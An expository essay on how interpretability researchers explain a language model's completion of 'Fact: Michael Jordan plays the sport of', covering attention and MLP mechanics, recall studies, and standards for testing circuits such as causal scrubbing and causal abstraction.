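# Explaining how a language model completes one factual prompt: single features, whole circuits and the standard of rigour

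## What happens inside a model when it completes a factual prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It acquires its abilities during training, when an algorithm adjusts its weights, which can number in the billions, to improve its predictions. Nobody writes down the steps the trained model takes to get from a question to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

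Factual recall is a popular test case because the prompt is short and the answer is often a single word. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small 18-layer model at the AI company Anthropic the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model answered "basketball" with 65% confidence.

### From the prompt to the prediction

The model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the name takes up two, "Michael" and "Jordan". A learned table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector: a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest. From then on every position in the prompt carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

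new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and what each layer added.

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and each head adds its output to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed that a head's work can be split into two parts. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines where the head attends. It compares the vector at the receiving position with the vector at every earlier position, and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. If A(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, the head adds to position i the sum over j of A(i,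 j) · W · x(j), where x(j) is the vector at position j and W is a fixed matrix. Once the weights are known, this operation is linear and fairly easy to study, but the weights are harder to study.

Heads can only move information from earlier positions to later ones. At "Jordan", the model therefore has no information from the words "plays the sport of", and whatever it computes about Jordan there can't depend on which fact is needed. The prediction comes from the last position, "of", whose vector initially contains nothing about basketball players. Heads have to carry information about the name and the word "sport" to that position.

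The other half of a layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, each with an input direction and an output direction. A neuron activates when the residual stream points far enough along its input direction, and then it adds its output direction to the stream. Because a neuron stays at or near zero below its threshold, it can compute things that a linear operation cannot. Suppose one number is 1 when the first name is Michael, another is 1 when the surname is Jordan, and each is 0 otherwise. A neuron that adds the two, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0 outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

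After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "of" by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, which the model then converts into a probability. The conversion is exponential, so a token whose logit is one point higher than another's gets about 2.7 times its probability. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit for "basketball" is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step. Researchers can therefore calculate how many points a given head or MLP added directly to "basketball", a method called direct logit attribution.

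### Why neurons make poor units

It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition*. An explanation of the Jordan prompt could then list the active neurons and be done. In practice most neurons in language models respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction spread over many neurons. (A feature here is a direction or learned unit that is active on a recognisable kind of input, or that promotes a recognisable kind of output.)

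Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. The network represented only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but more than two when each was rarely active. Features whose directions are not at right angles interfere with each other, but two rare features are seldom active together, so the interference does little harm. Features for facts are also rarely active, since most texts mention neither Michael Jordan nor any given baseball player.

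Researchers use two tools to try to undo this packing. One is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's activations. It computes many feature activations from a vector, then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the features' directions. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the amount of feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any token. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "basketball".

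A sparse autoencoder describes what is in a vector at one point in the model, but not how a layer turned one vector into the next. A transcoder has the same shape, but researchers train it to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It can then stand in for the layer, which lets researchers study how features in one layer act on features in another. Ameisen and colleagues chose transcoders over sparse autoencoders for this reason. Both tools are approximations, and their features fail to reconstruct some part of the activations.

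### Switching parts off, swapping them and turning them up

A label for a neuron or feature is a guess about what it does. Researchers test the guess by interfering with the model and observing the output.

Ablation means switching off part of a model, which can be done in more than one way. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind found a neuron in a model called Pythia 2.8B that was more active on the names of baseball players than on those of other athletes. With the neuron intact, the model's average loss on baseball players was 0.167, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 85% for the right sport. When the team fixed the neuron at its average value, the loss rose to 0.284, or about 75%. When they set it to zero, the loss rose to 0.559, or about 57%. The neuron clearly matters in both tests, but setting it to zero increased the loss about three times as much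 as fixing it at its average.

Patching means replacing an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. For example, researchers can run the model on a prompt about a basketball player, but replace one head's output with its output from a prompt about a baseball player. If the model's preference for "basketball" over "baseball" shrinks, the head was carrying information about the sport. Google DeepMind's team did this for every head and MLP layer at the last position and found that only a few had any meaningful direct effect. Unlike ablation, patching gives the model an activation of a kind it produces in ordinary use.

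Steering means setting a feature to a chosen strength, which may be negative. Ameisen and colleagues often set features to the negative of their original value. On the Jordan prompt, they separately suppressed a group of features tied to the name and a group tied to "sport". Each time, the logit for "basketball" changed a lot while the other group changed much less, which suggests that the name and the word "sport" influence the answer by parallel routes.

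### Three stages of recall

Researchers had studied factual recall in terms of whole layers and attention heads well before anyone traced the Jordan prompt through individual features. The most influential account is *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They took about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 (a 48-layer version) and GPT-J (28 layers), keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly. In a typical prompt, "Beats Music is owned by", they call "Beats Music" the subject, "is owned by" the relation and the correct answer, "Apple", the attribute. For the Jordan prompt, the attribute is "basketball".

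They first tested when information reaches the last position. They blocked that position from attending to the subject, over a window of several neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. So information about the relation arrives before information about the subject, regardless of which comes first in the sentence.

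To find out what the subject's vector contains by the time it travels, Geva and colleagues passed it through the unembedding, as if the model had stopped there, and read off the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's vector gave words such as "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". They then counted how many of the 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last token of the subject's name, this share rose through the layers to nearly half. The early MLP layers contribute most to this rise. Zeroing ten consecutive ones lowered the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues call the process enrichment: the model adds many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token, before it has any information about which one the prompt will ask for.

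The last stage is extraction. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction when an attention layer's update to the last position had the final answer as its top-scoring token. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer did this for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The attention heads do more than copy the top-ranked token from the subject's vector, since the correct attribute had an average rank of about 1,000 there.

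Geva and colleagues used a patching experiment to test whether extraction needs enrichment or could work from the raw name. They took the subject's vectors from an early layer and fed them to the attention layers further up, as though enrichment had stopped at that point. The extraction rate fell by up to 50%. The same treatment of the other positions had a weaker effect, so the vectors for a phrase like "plays the sport of" are ready very early, while the vector for "Jordan" needs several layers of processing.

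Geva and colleagues state two caveats to their account. Reading an intermediate vector through the unembedding is only an approximation, and a worse one in early layers. Blocking attention at some layers also does not stop information that had already moved between positions in earlier layers. Their figures also present a difficulty, because in at least a fifth of the prompts no single attention or MLP layer ranked the right token first by itself, even though the model answered all of these prompts correctly.

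### Answers as sums

A model can give the right answer even when no single layer does. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) suggests that several parts each push towards the right answer for different reasons, and that this answer gets the highest total. Its toy example is a network that must decide whether a number is divisible by 6. The network could memorise the multiples of 6. It could also combine two components that cannot do the task alone, one adding a point for even numbers and the other adding a point for multiples of 3, and say yes when the total passes 1.5.

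Chughtai and colleagues identified four mechanisms in a study of 106 prompts, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They refined direct logit attribution by splitting each head's contribution to "basketball" into a part from the name and a part from the words after it. This is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to.

- Subject heads draw at least ten times as much of their contribution from the name as from the relation. One such head extracts the sport of whichever athlete the prompt names.
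- Relation heads show the opposite ratio. On "plays the sport of" they raise a whole range of sports, whoever the subject is.
- Mixed heads attend to both places and add up both kinds of push.
- MLP layers at the last position also raise many sports at once, without favouring the right one.

Subject heads respond to the subject's name, and the question makes little difference to them. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still significantly boosts "basketball". Other mechanisms now boost countries, which keeps "basketball" from being the answer. The lower-ranked answers to another prompt show the same effect. After "Fact: Tom Brady plays the sport of", the model ranks "football" first, but golf and baseball are third and fourth, and "quarterback", which is not a sport, is fifth.

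An explanation of the Jordan prompt should include any mechanism that raises all sports by the same amount, because without it the model might not name a sport at all. Many studies measure how much the model prefers one answer to a rival, say "basketball" to "football", and such a mechanism cancels out of that measure. Chughtai and colleagues are right to emphasise this, but they do not try to quantify how much each mechanism matters. They also concede that the line between mixed heads and the others is somewhat arbitrary, and direct logit attribution does not capture the effects a head has through later layers.

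*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the canonical picture, in which subject information gathers at the last token of the subject's name and attention carries relation information to later positions. It lists the additive mechanisms among the refinements of this picture.

### The lookup that nobody could take apart

None of this explains the most interesting step. Somewhere in the early MLP layers, the model turns "Michael" and "Jordan" into a vector from which one can read off "basketball". A team at Google DeepMind led by Neel Nanda tried to explain how in a 2023 series of posts called *Fact Finding*. They chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. Athletes suit the purpose because the sport depends on the whole name. Knowing that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan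 played basketball doesn't tell you which sport a Michael Duncan would play.

The team began by removing everything the model could do without, which left three steps. The first two layers bring the tokens of the name together at its last position. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined tokens into a representation of the athlete. Finally, a few heads, especially head 20 in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt. This last step is simple enough that when the team replaced it with a linear readout built from that head's own weights, accuracy at picking among the three sports only fell from 100% to 98%. When they also ablated all attention from layer 2 onwards and stopped the lookup at layer 6, accuracy was still about 85%. So five MLP layers of a working language model hold most of the mapping from athletes to sports, but the team still had to explain how.

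The simplest idea was that individual neurons recognise individual names, as the Michael-and-Jordan neuron above does, and write out all the facts about the person in one step. Google DeepMind's team derived three predictions from this idea, and all three failed.

Cutting the connections between the five layers did significant damage, especially the connections from layer 2. The layers should not depend on one another if every neuron works directly from the raw name. The team also took nine facts about Jordan that the model could supply and ablated the neurons one at a time. A neuron's importance for one fact barely predicted its importance for another, whereas a neuron that recognises Jordan should matter equally for every fact about him. The only moderate correlation was between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games, perhaps because both answers are years.

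The last prediction was that the neurons that feed the sport-carrying head directly are the ones that combine first name and surname. To measure this, the team took a neuron's activation on the full name, subtracted its activation on names that share only the first name or only the surname, and added back its activation on names that share neither. The result is zero for a neuron that just adds up evidence from the two tokens, and positive for one that requires both. For the median neuron, only about 23% of this effect arose in the neuron itself, and the rest came from earlier layers.

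The team's other idea, called hash and lookup after the hash functions of computer science, added an intermediate step. Early layers might scramble each name into a nearly random code, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer resemble each other, and later layers might look up the code. In support of this, the MLP layers went 60% to 70% of the way towards destroying the additive structure of first name plus surname. But pure scrambling should leave no trace of the sport until the lookup begins, and a simple classifier could read the sport gradually better from layer to layer, with no sharp jump. The early layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which is inconsistent with pure scrambling too. The team found no way to refute a weaker version, in which the early layers scramble names and also store some facts, but that is little evidence for it.

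The project stopped there, after six or seven person-months. The baseball neuron was one of the few parts that made sense on its own, and even it was active on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links". The team described the ambitious version of its goal as mostly a failure. It advised others to treat the early MLP layers as a lookup table, and to study the table's outputs and how later layers use them. The team argues that memorised facts have no structure to find. For example, the fact that Tim Duncan plays basketball has nothing to do with the fact that George Brett plays baseball. This argument is plausible, though a little convenient as an explanation for the failure. The five layers have some 50,000 neurons in total and the study used 1,500 facts, so many different accounts of the neurons would have fitted the data equally well. The team acknowledges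 this weakness and does not claim that the lookup is impossible to explain.

### Is a fact in one place?

Later research has gone in two directions. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers the subject's vector must pass through for the model to answer correctly. Using 2,000 prompts for each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for the smallest sufficient set of layers. At the layers outside that set, they replaced the subject's vectors with those of a different subject, for example Angela Merkel's with Bill Gates's.

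On average the necessary processing was complete by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which agrees with the older picture. But it nearly always took several layers, and often skipped some in between. In about 80% of cases, a second set of layers, longer and deeper in the model, could do the same job. In 44% of Llama's cases, later layers failed to produce the answer when they received only the finished vector, without its earlier versions. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common view that facts are located in particular MLP layers is misleading. They leave open whether a model ever uses the second set of layers when no one is interfering with it.

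In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found neurons that were much closer to the idea that had failed in Pythia. They searched seven models for single neurons that respond steadily to one person or place across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the best candidates were in layers 0 to 5. Setting the candidate for Barack Obama to minus three times its normal activation cut the model's score on facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but barely changed its score on facts about Donald Trump. Of 200 such neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. They also replaced names with a placeholder, "X", and activated the matching neuron at that position. On questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was then among the top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated someone else's neuron.

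These striking results come from one model. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six, and all 200 subjects were popular ones. The two studies may also be more compatible than they look. A single neuron could mark that the text is about Obama, while several further layers assemble the facts about him. If so, switching off the neuron would remove all the facts at once even though none of them is stored in it. Neither study establishes whether this is how Anthropic's 18-layer model handles Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues report a complex set of mechanisms at the "Jordan" position. These include a feature in layer 1 that already responds to "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and some features that also respond to unrelated concepts.

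Another approach is to build the lookup by hand. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the weights of an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts, so we know exactly how it stores them. They call this constructive, as opposed to mechanistic, interpretability. The formula shows one way an MLP can store facts, but it doesn't establish whether trained MLPs store them the same way.

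### What remains open for a single prompt

If all of these findings carry over to Anthropic's model, one could say that early MLP layers enrich the vector at "Jordan", that heads bring "sport" and later "basketball" to the final "of", and that the pushes add up. This describes how such prompts usually go. Geva and colleagues observed attention extracting the answer in about two thirds of cases, and their account doesn't show whether the Jordan prompt is one of them.

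The parts it names are also too large. The same head or MLP layer helps complete all sorts of other text, so saying that a head contributed to "basketball" doesn't identify which piece of information it moved. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues later traced the prompt through features instead. The knockout experiments also show that the last position needs to attend to "Jordan", but not what in the vectors at those two positions makes it do so.

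Finally, the simplified circuit from *Fact Finding* picks among three sports, whereas the real model chose from its whole vocabulary and gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. Explaining this completion would require showing where that number comes from, whether the listed parts would produce it on their own, and whether the model would fail to produce it without them. None of the studies of layers and heads attempted this for a single prompt.

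## What would a rigorous end-to-end explanation have to show?

A full list of the multiplications a model does on the Jordan prompt would be an exact explanation and easy to produce, but nobody would learn anything from reading it. A model does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. For Pythia 2.8B and a prompt of about eight tokens, the list would contain some 20 billion multiplications with their results, ending with the probability of "basketball" to any desired precision.

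Researchers who test circuits have the same problem. A circuit is a set of connected features or model parts that supposedly produces a behaviour. Two obvious tests are whether it reproduces the model's output and whether it includes everything that matters. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the entire network passes both perfectly. They cite a proposal to grade circuits on simplicity too.

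An explanation has to be short enough to understand and still predict what happens when somebody changes the prompt or the model. The rule "If the prompt is 'Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of', answer 'basketball'" is short and always right about this prompt, but it can't be used to predict what the model would answer for Babe Ruth, or with one of its heads switched off. The printout has the same defect, because its numbers hold for only one prompt. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of the field as intelligible algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a model's low-level details. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) defines the field partly by the requirement that its explanations be causal and falsifiable.

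### Eight requirements

For the Jordan prompt, these general demands come down to eight specific ones.

The explanation has to trace every step from the words of the prompt to the logit for "basketball". *Fact Finding* does not explain how five MLP layers turn a name into a sport. Graphs of features are incomplete for a different reason, which is that transcoders fail to reproduce part of what each layer computes. Researchers measure how much of the computation a graph captures with a "replacement score". In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases the unexplained part is large enough to stop them from tracing the important circuits.

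The listed parts should also be sufficient, meaning that they should reproduce the model's output when run without the rest of the model. Many papers call this faithfulness. For the Jordan prompt, the parts should give "basketball" a probability of about 65%. If they rank "basketball" first but give it a probability of only 20%, the explanation accounts for the choice of word but not for its probability.

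The test for necessity is the reverse. Removing the listed parts should stop the model from answering "basketball". If it still gives that answer, the explanation has missed something.

Minimality means that every listed part contributes to the model's answer. Without this requirement, a researcher could pass the tests for sufficiency and necessity by adding heads until the circuit included the whole network.

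The explanation must also describe the steps that the original model takes, because different steps can lead to the same output. Ameisen and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness, and measure it by making the same change inside the original model and its transcoder-based substitute and comparing the effects. Lindsey and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. There is evidence that language models represent numbers on a kind of helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but graphs built from transcoders show lookup tables for combinations of inputs, which also give the right sum. Similarly, a graph for the Jordan prompt could show one feature recognising the full name when the original model does this gradually over several layers.

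A full explanation also has to show why some heads attend from the last position to "Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues take the attention weights as given when they build a graph, so the graph shows what information the heads moved but not why they moved it.

Labels have to match what the features do. In their graph for the Jordan prompt, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature in the group for Michael Jordan and other celebrities even though it is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They reasonably kept it because it plays a relevant role on this prompt, but anyone relying on the group's label would mispredict what the feature does in a business report. The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes a strict test for labels, which is to predict a feature's activations from its label alone, replace the real activations in the model with the predictions,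 and check whether the model performs as well as before.

Finally, the explanation must state which alternative it is contrasting the answer with, because "why basketball?" is several questions at once. The model answers "basketball" rather than "baseball" because of the name, and names a sport rather than a country because of the word "sport". It could also have declined to answer. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes features that seem to be active only on people and things that a model can recall facts about, or only on those it can't. Steering these features made models answer "I don't know" to simple questions, or invent answers to questions they would otherwise have declined. Such a feature could be essential to the Jordan completion without explaining why the model answered "basketball" rather than "baseball", since a prompt about a famous baseball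 player would activate it just as much.

### When the model has a backup

Necessity and minimality are hard to satisfy together when a model computes the same answer twice. Suppose two paths, A and B, carry evidence for "basketball" to the last position, and the answer's score is

score = min(4, a + b), with a = b = 4.

The cap stands for any point beyond which more evidence stops raising the score.

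| Paths left running | a + b | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 4 |
| A only | 4 | 4 |
| B only | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Path A alone gives the full score of 4, so the circuit {A} is sufficient. But removing A from the model also leaves a score of 4, so the circuit is incomplete. Anyone who relied on it would wrongly predict that the model fails without A. A researcher who ablated one path at a time would wrongly conclude that neither path matters.

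The circuit {A, B} gives the right prediction, because removing both paths brings the score to 0. But it fails a simple check for minimality, because either path is dispensable while the other is running. The solution is to test A after removing B, when removing A lowers the score from 4 to 0. This means testing combinations of parts, and there are far too many to test them all. GPT-2 small, which is often used in such studies, has 144 attention heads and so more than 10^43 possible sets of heads.

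In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) found what looks like the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The task was indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt mentions that Mary and John visited a shop and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Mahale used patching on 50 such prompts to find the six heads with the largest effects. These heads scored 100% on sufficiency, but ablating them reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 22% on average. Mahale concludes that the model has backup mechanisms spread over other heads.

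This may well be true, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. Mahale's formula for sufficiency adds up the contributions of the individual heads, which is not the same as running the model on those heads alone. By another measure in the same paper, the six heads account for 61.4% of the preference for the right name. Ablating six randomly chosen heads reduced the preference by 28.8%, more than ablating the six important ones. A backup could explain why the important heads were easy to replace, but not why ablating random heads had a larger effect, which suggests a problem with the measurement or the selection of heads.

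The evidence of redundancy is better for factual prompts, where Hochman and colleagues usually found a second set of layers that could do the same job. Anyone explaining the Jordan prompt should probably expect a backup. Some backups stay inactive until another part of the model fails, a behaviour known as self-repair. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists self-repair among the obstacles to reverse engineering, because an ablation then measures the damage after the rest of the model has partly compensated for it.

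### Causal scrubbing

Ablating parts one by one tests each part but not the whole explanation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) gives the whole explanation a single score. The researcher writes a hypothesis in three pieces: a graph of the model's computations, a smaller graph of human-readable steps, and a mapping from each step to a part of the model.

For prompts of the form "Fact: X plays the sport of", where X is an athlete, one hypothesis is that the vector at the end of the name represents the athlete's sport by layer 6. Under this hypothesis, a few attention heads then carry the sport to the last position, and no other information about the name matters.

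If this hypothesis is right, two kinds of swap should not make the model worse at naming Michael Jordan's sport. A researcher can replace Jordan's vector with Tim Duncan's, because both men played basketball and the vector should represent nothing else important. The outputs of the remaining heads can come from a prompt about any athlete, such as the baseball player George Brett, because those heads should carry nothing important about the name.

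The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can in the same run, working backwards from the output to the tokens. For each activation that matters under the hypothesis, it picks a random prompt on which the corresponding human-readable step has the same value, and takes the activation from there. It then does the same for that activation's inputs. For activations that don't matter under the hypothesis, it can use any prompt in the data. In one of Redwood's tests, a single run combined pieces of up to 51 inputs. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains after the swaps.

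Redwood first applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Redwood tested three claims about how the model does this. One pair of claims recovered 88% of the model's performance, another pair recovered 84%, and all three together recovered 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so it tends to score lower.

The other test concerned induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen before, such as predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". Redwood Research tested an existing simple account of the heads that do this and found that it recovered only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. Adding several more routes for the information raised this to 86%. The simple account was seriously incomplete rather than wrong, and ordinary ablations had not made this obvious.

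Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is right. If two properties always occur together in the data, swaps cannot distinguish them. Redwood Research also warns about parts of the model that work against the answer. Suppose one head lowers the logit for "basketball". If the hypothesis leaves this head out, the algorithm can scramble the head's output, which could stop it from lowering the logit and make the incomplete hypothesis look better than it is.

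### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the model's performance intact. A hypothesis about the Jordan prompt should also predict which swaps will change the answer, and to what. Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction provides a way to state such predictions.

The researcher starts with a simple causal model of the task. In this case it might have a variable V for the athlete's sport, which depends on the name, and an answer that equals V whenever the prompt asks for a sport. The researcher then proposes an alignment, meaning a claim that some set of activations Z in the network plays the role of V. To test it, they run the network on the Jordan prompt but replace Z with its value from a prompt about Babe Ruth. This is patching again, under the name interchange intervention. In the simple model, they make the matching change by setting V to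 Ruth's sport. The two should agree:

network(Jordan prompt, with Z from Ruth) = simple model(Jordan prompt, with V from Ruth) = "baseball".

If they agree for every pair of prompts in some collection, the simple model is an accurate summary of the network on that collection, at least as far as V is concerned.

Well-chosen pairs also test the label. If Z represents only the sport, swapping in the value from a prompt about Pelé should change how the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", but not how it completes "Michael Jordan is from the country of". If both completions change, Z contains more than the sport, perhaps the athlete's whole identity.

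The weak point is the alignment, because researchers have to guess where V is in the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss a causal structure that exists. A failed test therefore counts against one placement of V but does not show that the network lacks V.

### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

Most published circuits are lists of heads and MLP layers and the connections between them, which is less than a full causal model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual demands on such circuits into statistical tests, starting with three strict ones.

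Equivalence is a strict form of sufficiency. Over random prompts for the task, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's score on a prompt, the condition is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1,

so the circuit should do better than the model on between 40% and 60% of the prompts.

Independence is a strict form of necessity. Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and score what remains of the model on each prompt. If the circuit contains everything relevant, these scores should be statistically independent of the intact model's scores. The researchers test this by repeatedly shuffling which scores are paired and comparing the dependence in the real pairs with that in the shuffled pairs.

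To test minimality, they need to know how small an effect has to be before a connection counts as useless. They add a random path to the circuit, which they assume does nothing, then remove one of its new connections and record the change in the score. They repeat this many times to get a range of effects for useless connections. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than removing these useless connections does. Because they remove connections one at a time, paths A and B from the example above would both look unnecessary.

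Shi and colleagues applied the three tests to six circuits. Two belonged to small models that researchers had compiled from a known program, and these passed all three. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Of the two from toy models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit that completes Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit that completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year both came from GPT-2 small, and both failed all three tests. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit were unnecessary, as were around half of those in the circuit for years.

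These circuits are still far better than chance. In a more lenient test of sufficiency, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with random circuits of various sizes. The two GPT-2 circuits matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The lenient test of necessity was less reliable. When the team replaced activations with ones from an altered prompt, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, which makes no sense if damage measures importance. This result disappeared when they set activations to zero instead.

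A circuit passes the strict tests for equivalence and independence when they fail to find a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference, so a pass is weaker evidence than it might seem.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues studied this dependence on method more thoroughly. They listed six choices a researcher makes when testing a circuit, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which token positions to ablate, and what to replace the ablated activations with. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of these choices.

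Wang and colleagues first tested the IOI circuit in 2023 and found that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues varied the method, they obtained scores above 100% and below 0%. A negative score means that the circuit favours the wrong name. Ablating single connections at specific positions best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit, and it gave a median well over 100%. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts also gave much higher scores than computing one percentage from the averages.

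Scores on individual prompts also varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts. A good average score on sports prompts would therefore be little evidence that the circuit explains how the model completes a prompt about Michael Jordan.

Some of the disagreement arises because different interventions remove different information. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny compiled model in which one connection carries only information about each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing and the connection appears irrelevant, but setting the activation to zero destroys the information and the connection appears essential. Both results are correct, and whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends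 on whether tracking positions is part of the task.

Miller and colleagues also tested the *Fact Finding* circuit in Pythia 2.8B on prompts almost identical to the Jordan prompt, including one about the American football player Phil Simms. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from a prompt about a player of another sport, the circuit picked the right sport 0% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three sports. Using average activations instead gave a much better result. The parts outside the circuit evidently carried the other player's sport to the output, where it outweighed the circuit's answer. Miller and colleagues note, fairly, that Google DeepMind's team had been trying to find where recall happens, not to isolate a complete circuit. But the example shows that a single accuracy figure means little without the method used to obtain it.

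### Comparisons for a single prompt

All of these tests need other prompts. A study of a thousand athletes already has them in its data set, but a researcher studying a single prompt has to choose them, and that choice largely determines the result.

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can only construct tests from the data it is given. If the data consist of the Jordan prompt alone, every swap replaces an activation with itself, so every hypothesis gets a perfect score. The equivalence test has a similar problem because it checks whether the circuit outperforms the model on about half of the prompts, which can't be measured with only one.

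Different comparisons isolate different parts of the computation:

| Source of the replacement activations | Question that the resulting circuit answers |
|---|---|
| "Fact: Babe Ruth plays the sport of" | Why basketball and not baseball? |
| "Fact: Michael Jordan is from the country of" | Why a sport and not a country? |
| The same question about an invented name | Why an answer and not "I don't know"? |
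| Average activations over ordinary text | Why this word, out of the whole vocabulary? |

A researcher who uses only the Babe Ruth prompt will find a small circuit without the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues described, because those heads promote the same sports on both prompts. Using averages over ordinary text would include these heads, along with a lot of machinery for grammar that few people would want in the explanation. Neither circuit is wrong, but the one from the Babe Ruth prompt can't account for the 65%.

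The Tim Duncan prompt has the same answer as the Jordan prompt, so if the model simply retrieves the sport, swapping their vectors should have little effect on the probability of "basketball". If the probability changes a lot, something about Jordan in particular contributes to the answer.

Comparisons with other athletes matter even when the goal is to explain one completion, not to build a theory of athletes in general. Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph for a single prompt as an "execution trace", which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it computes x + y. The Jordan explanation can legitimately be a trace of this kind. But it still contains causal claims, such as that the answer depends on the name through a certain head, and a causal claim is about what would happen if something were different. Even with these comparisons, two different circuits can pass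 the same tests, and a sample of swaps does not prove a claim about all of them.

### Is full rigour worth pursuing?

Existing explanations do poorly by these standards. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of causal scrubbing, later commented under Redwood Research's post that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and that doing so was probably infeasible. He thought the method's main contribution was its negative results, and the group gave up interpretability a few months later. He suspects that few others adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that it had worked reasonably well on many toy models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic.

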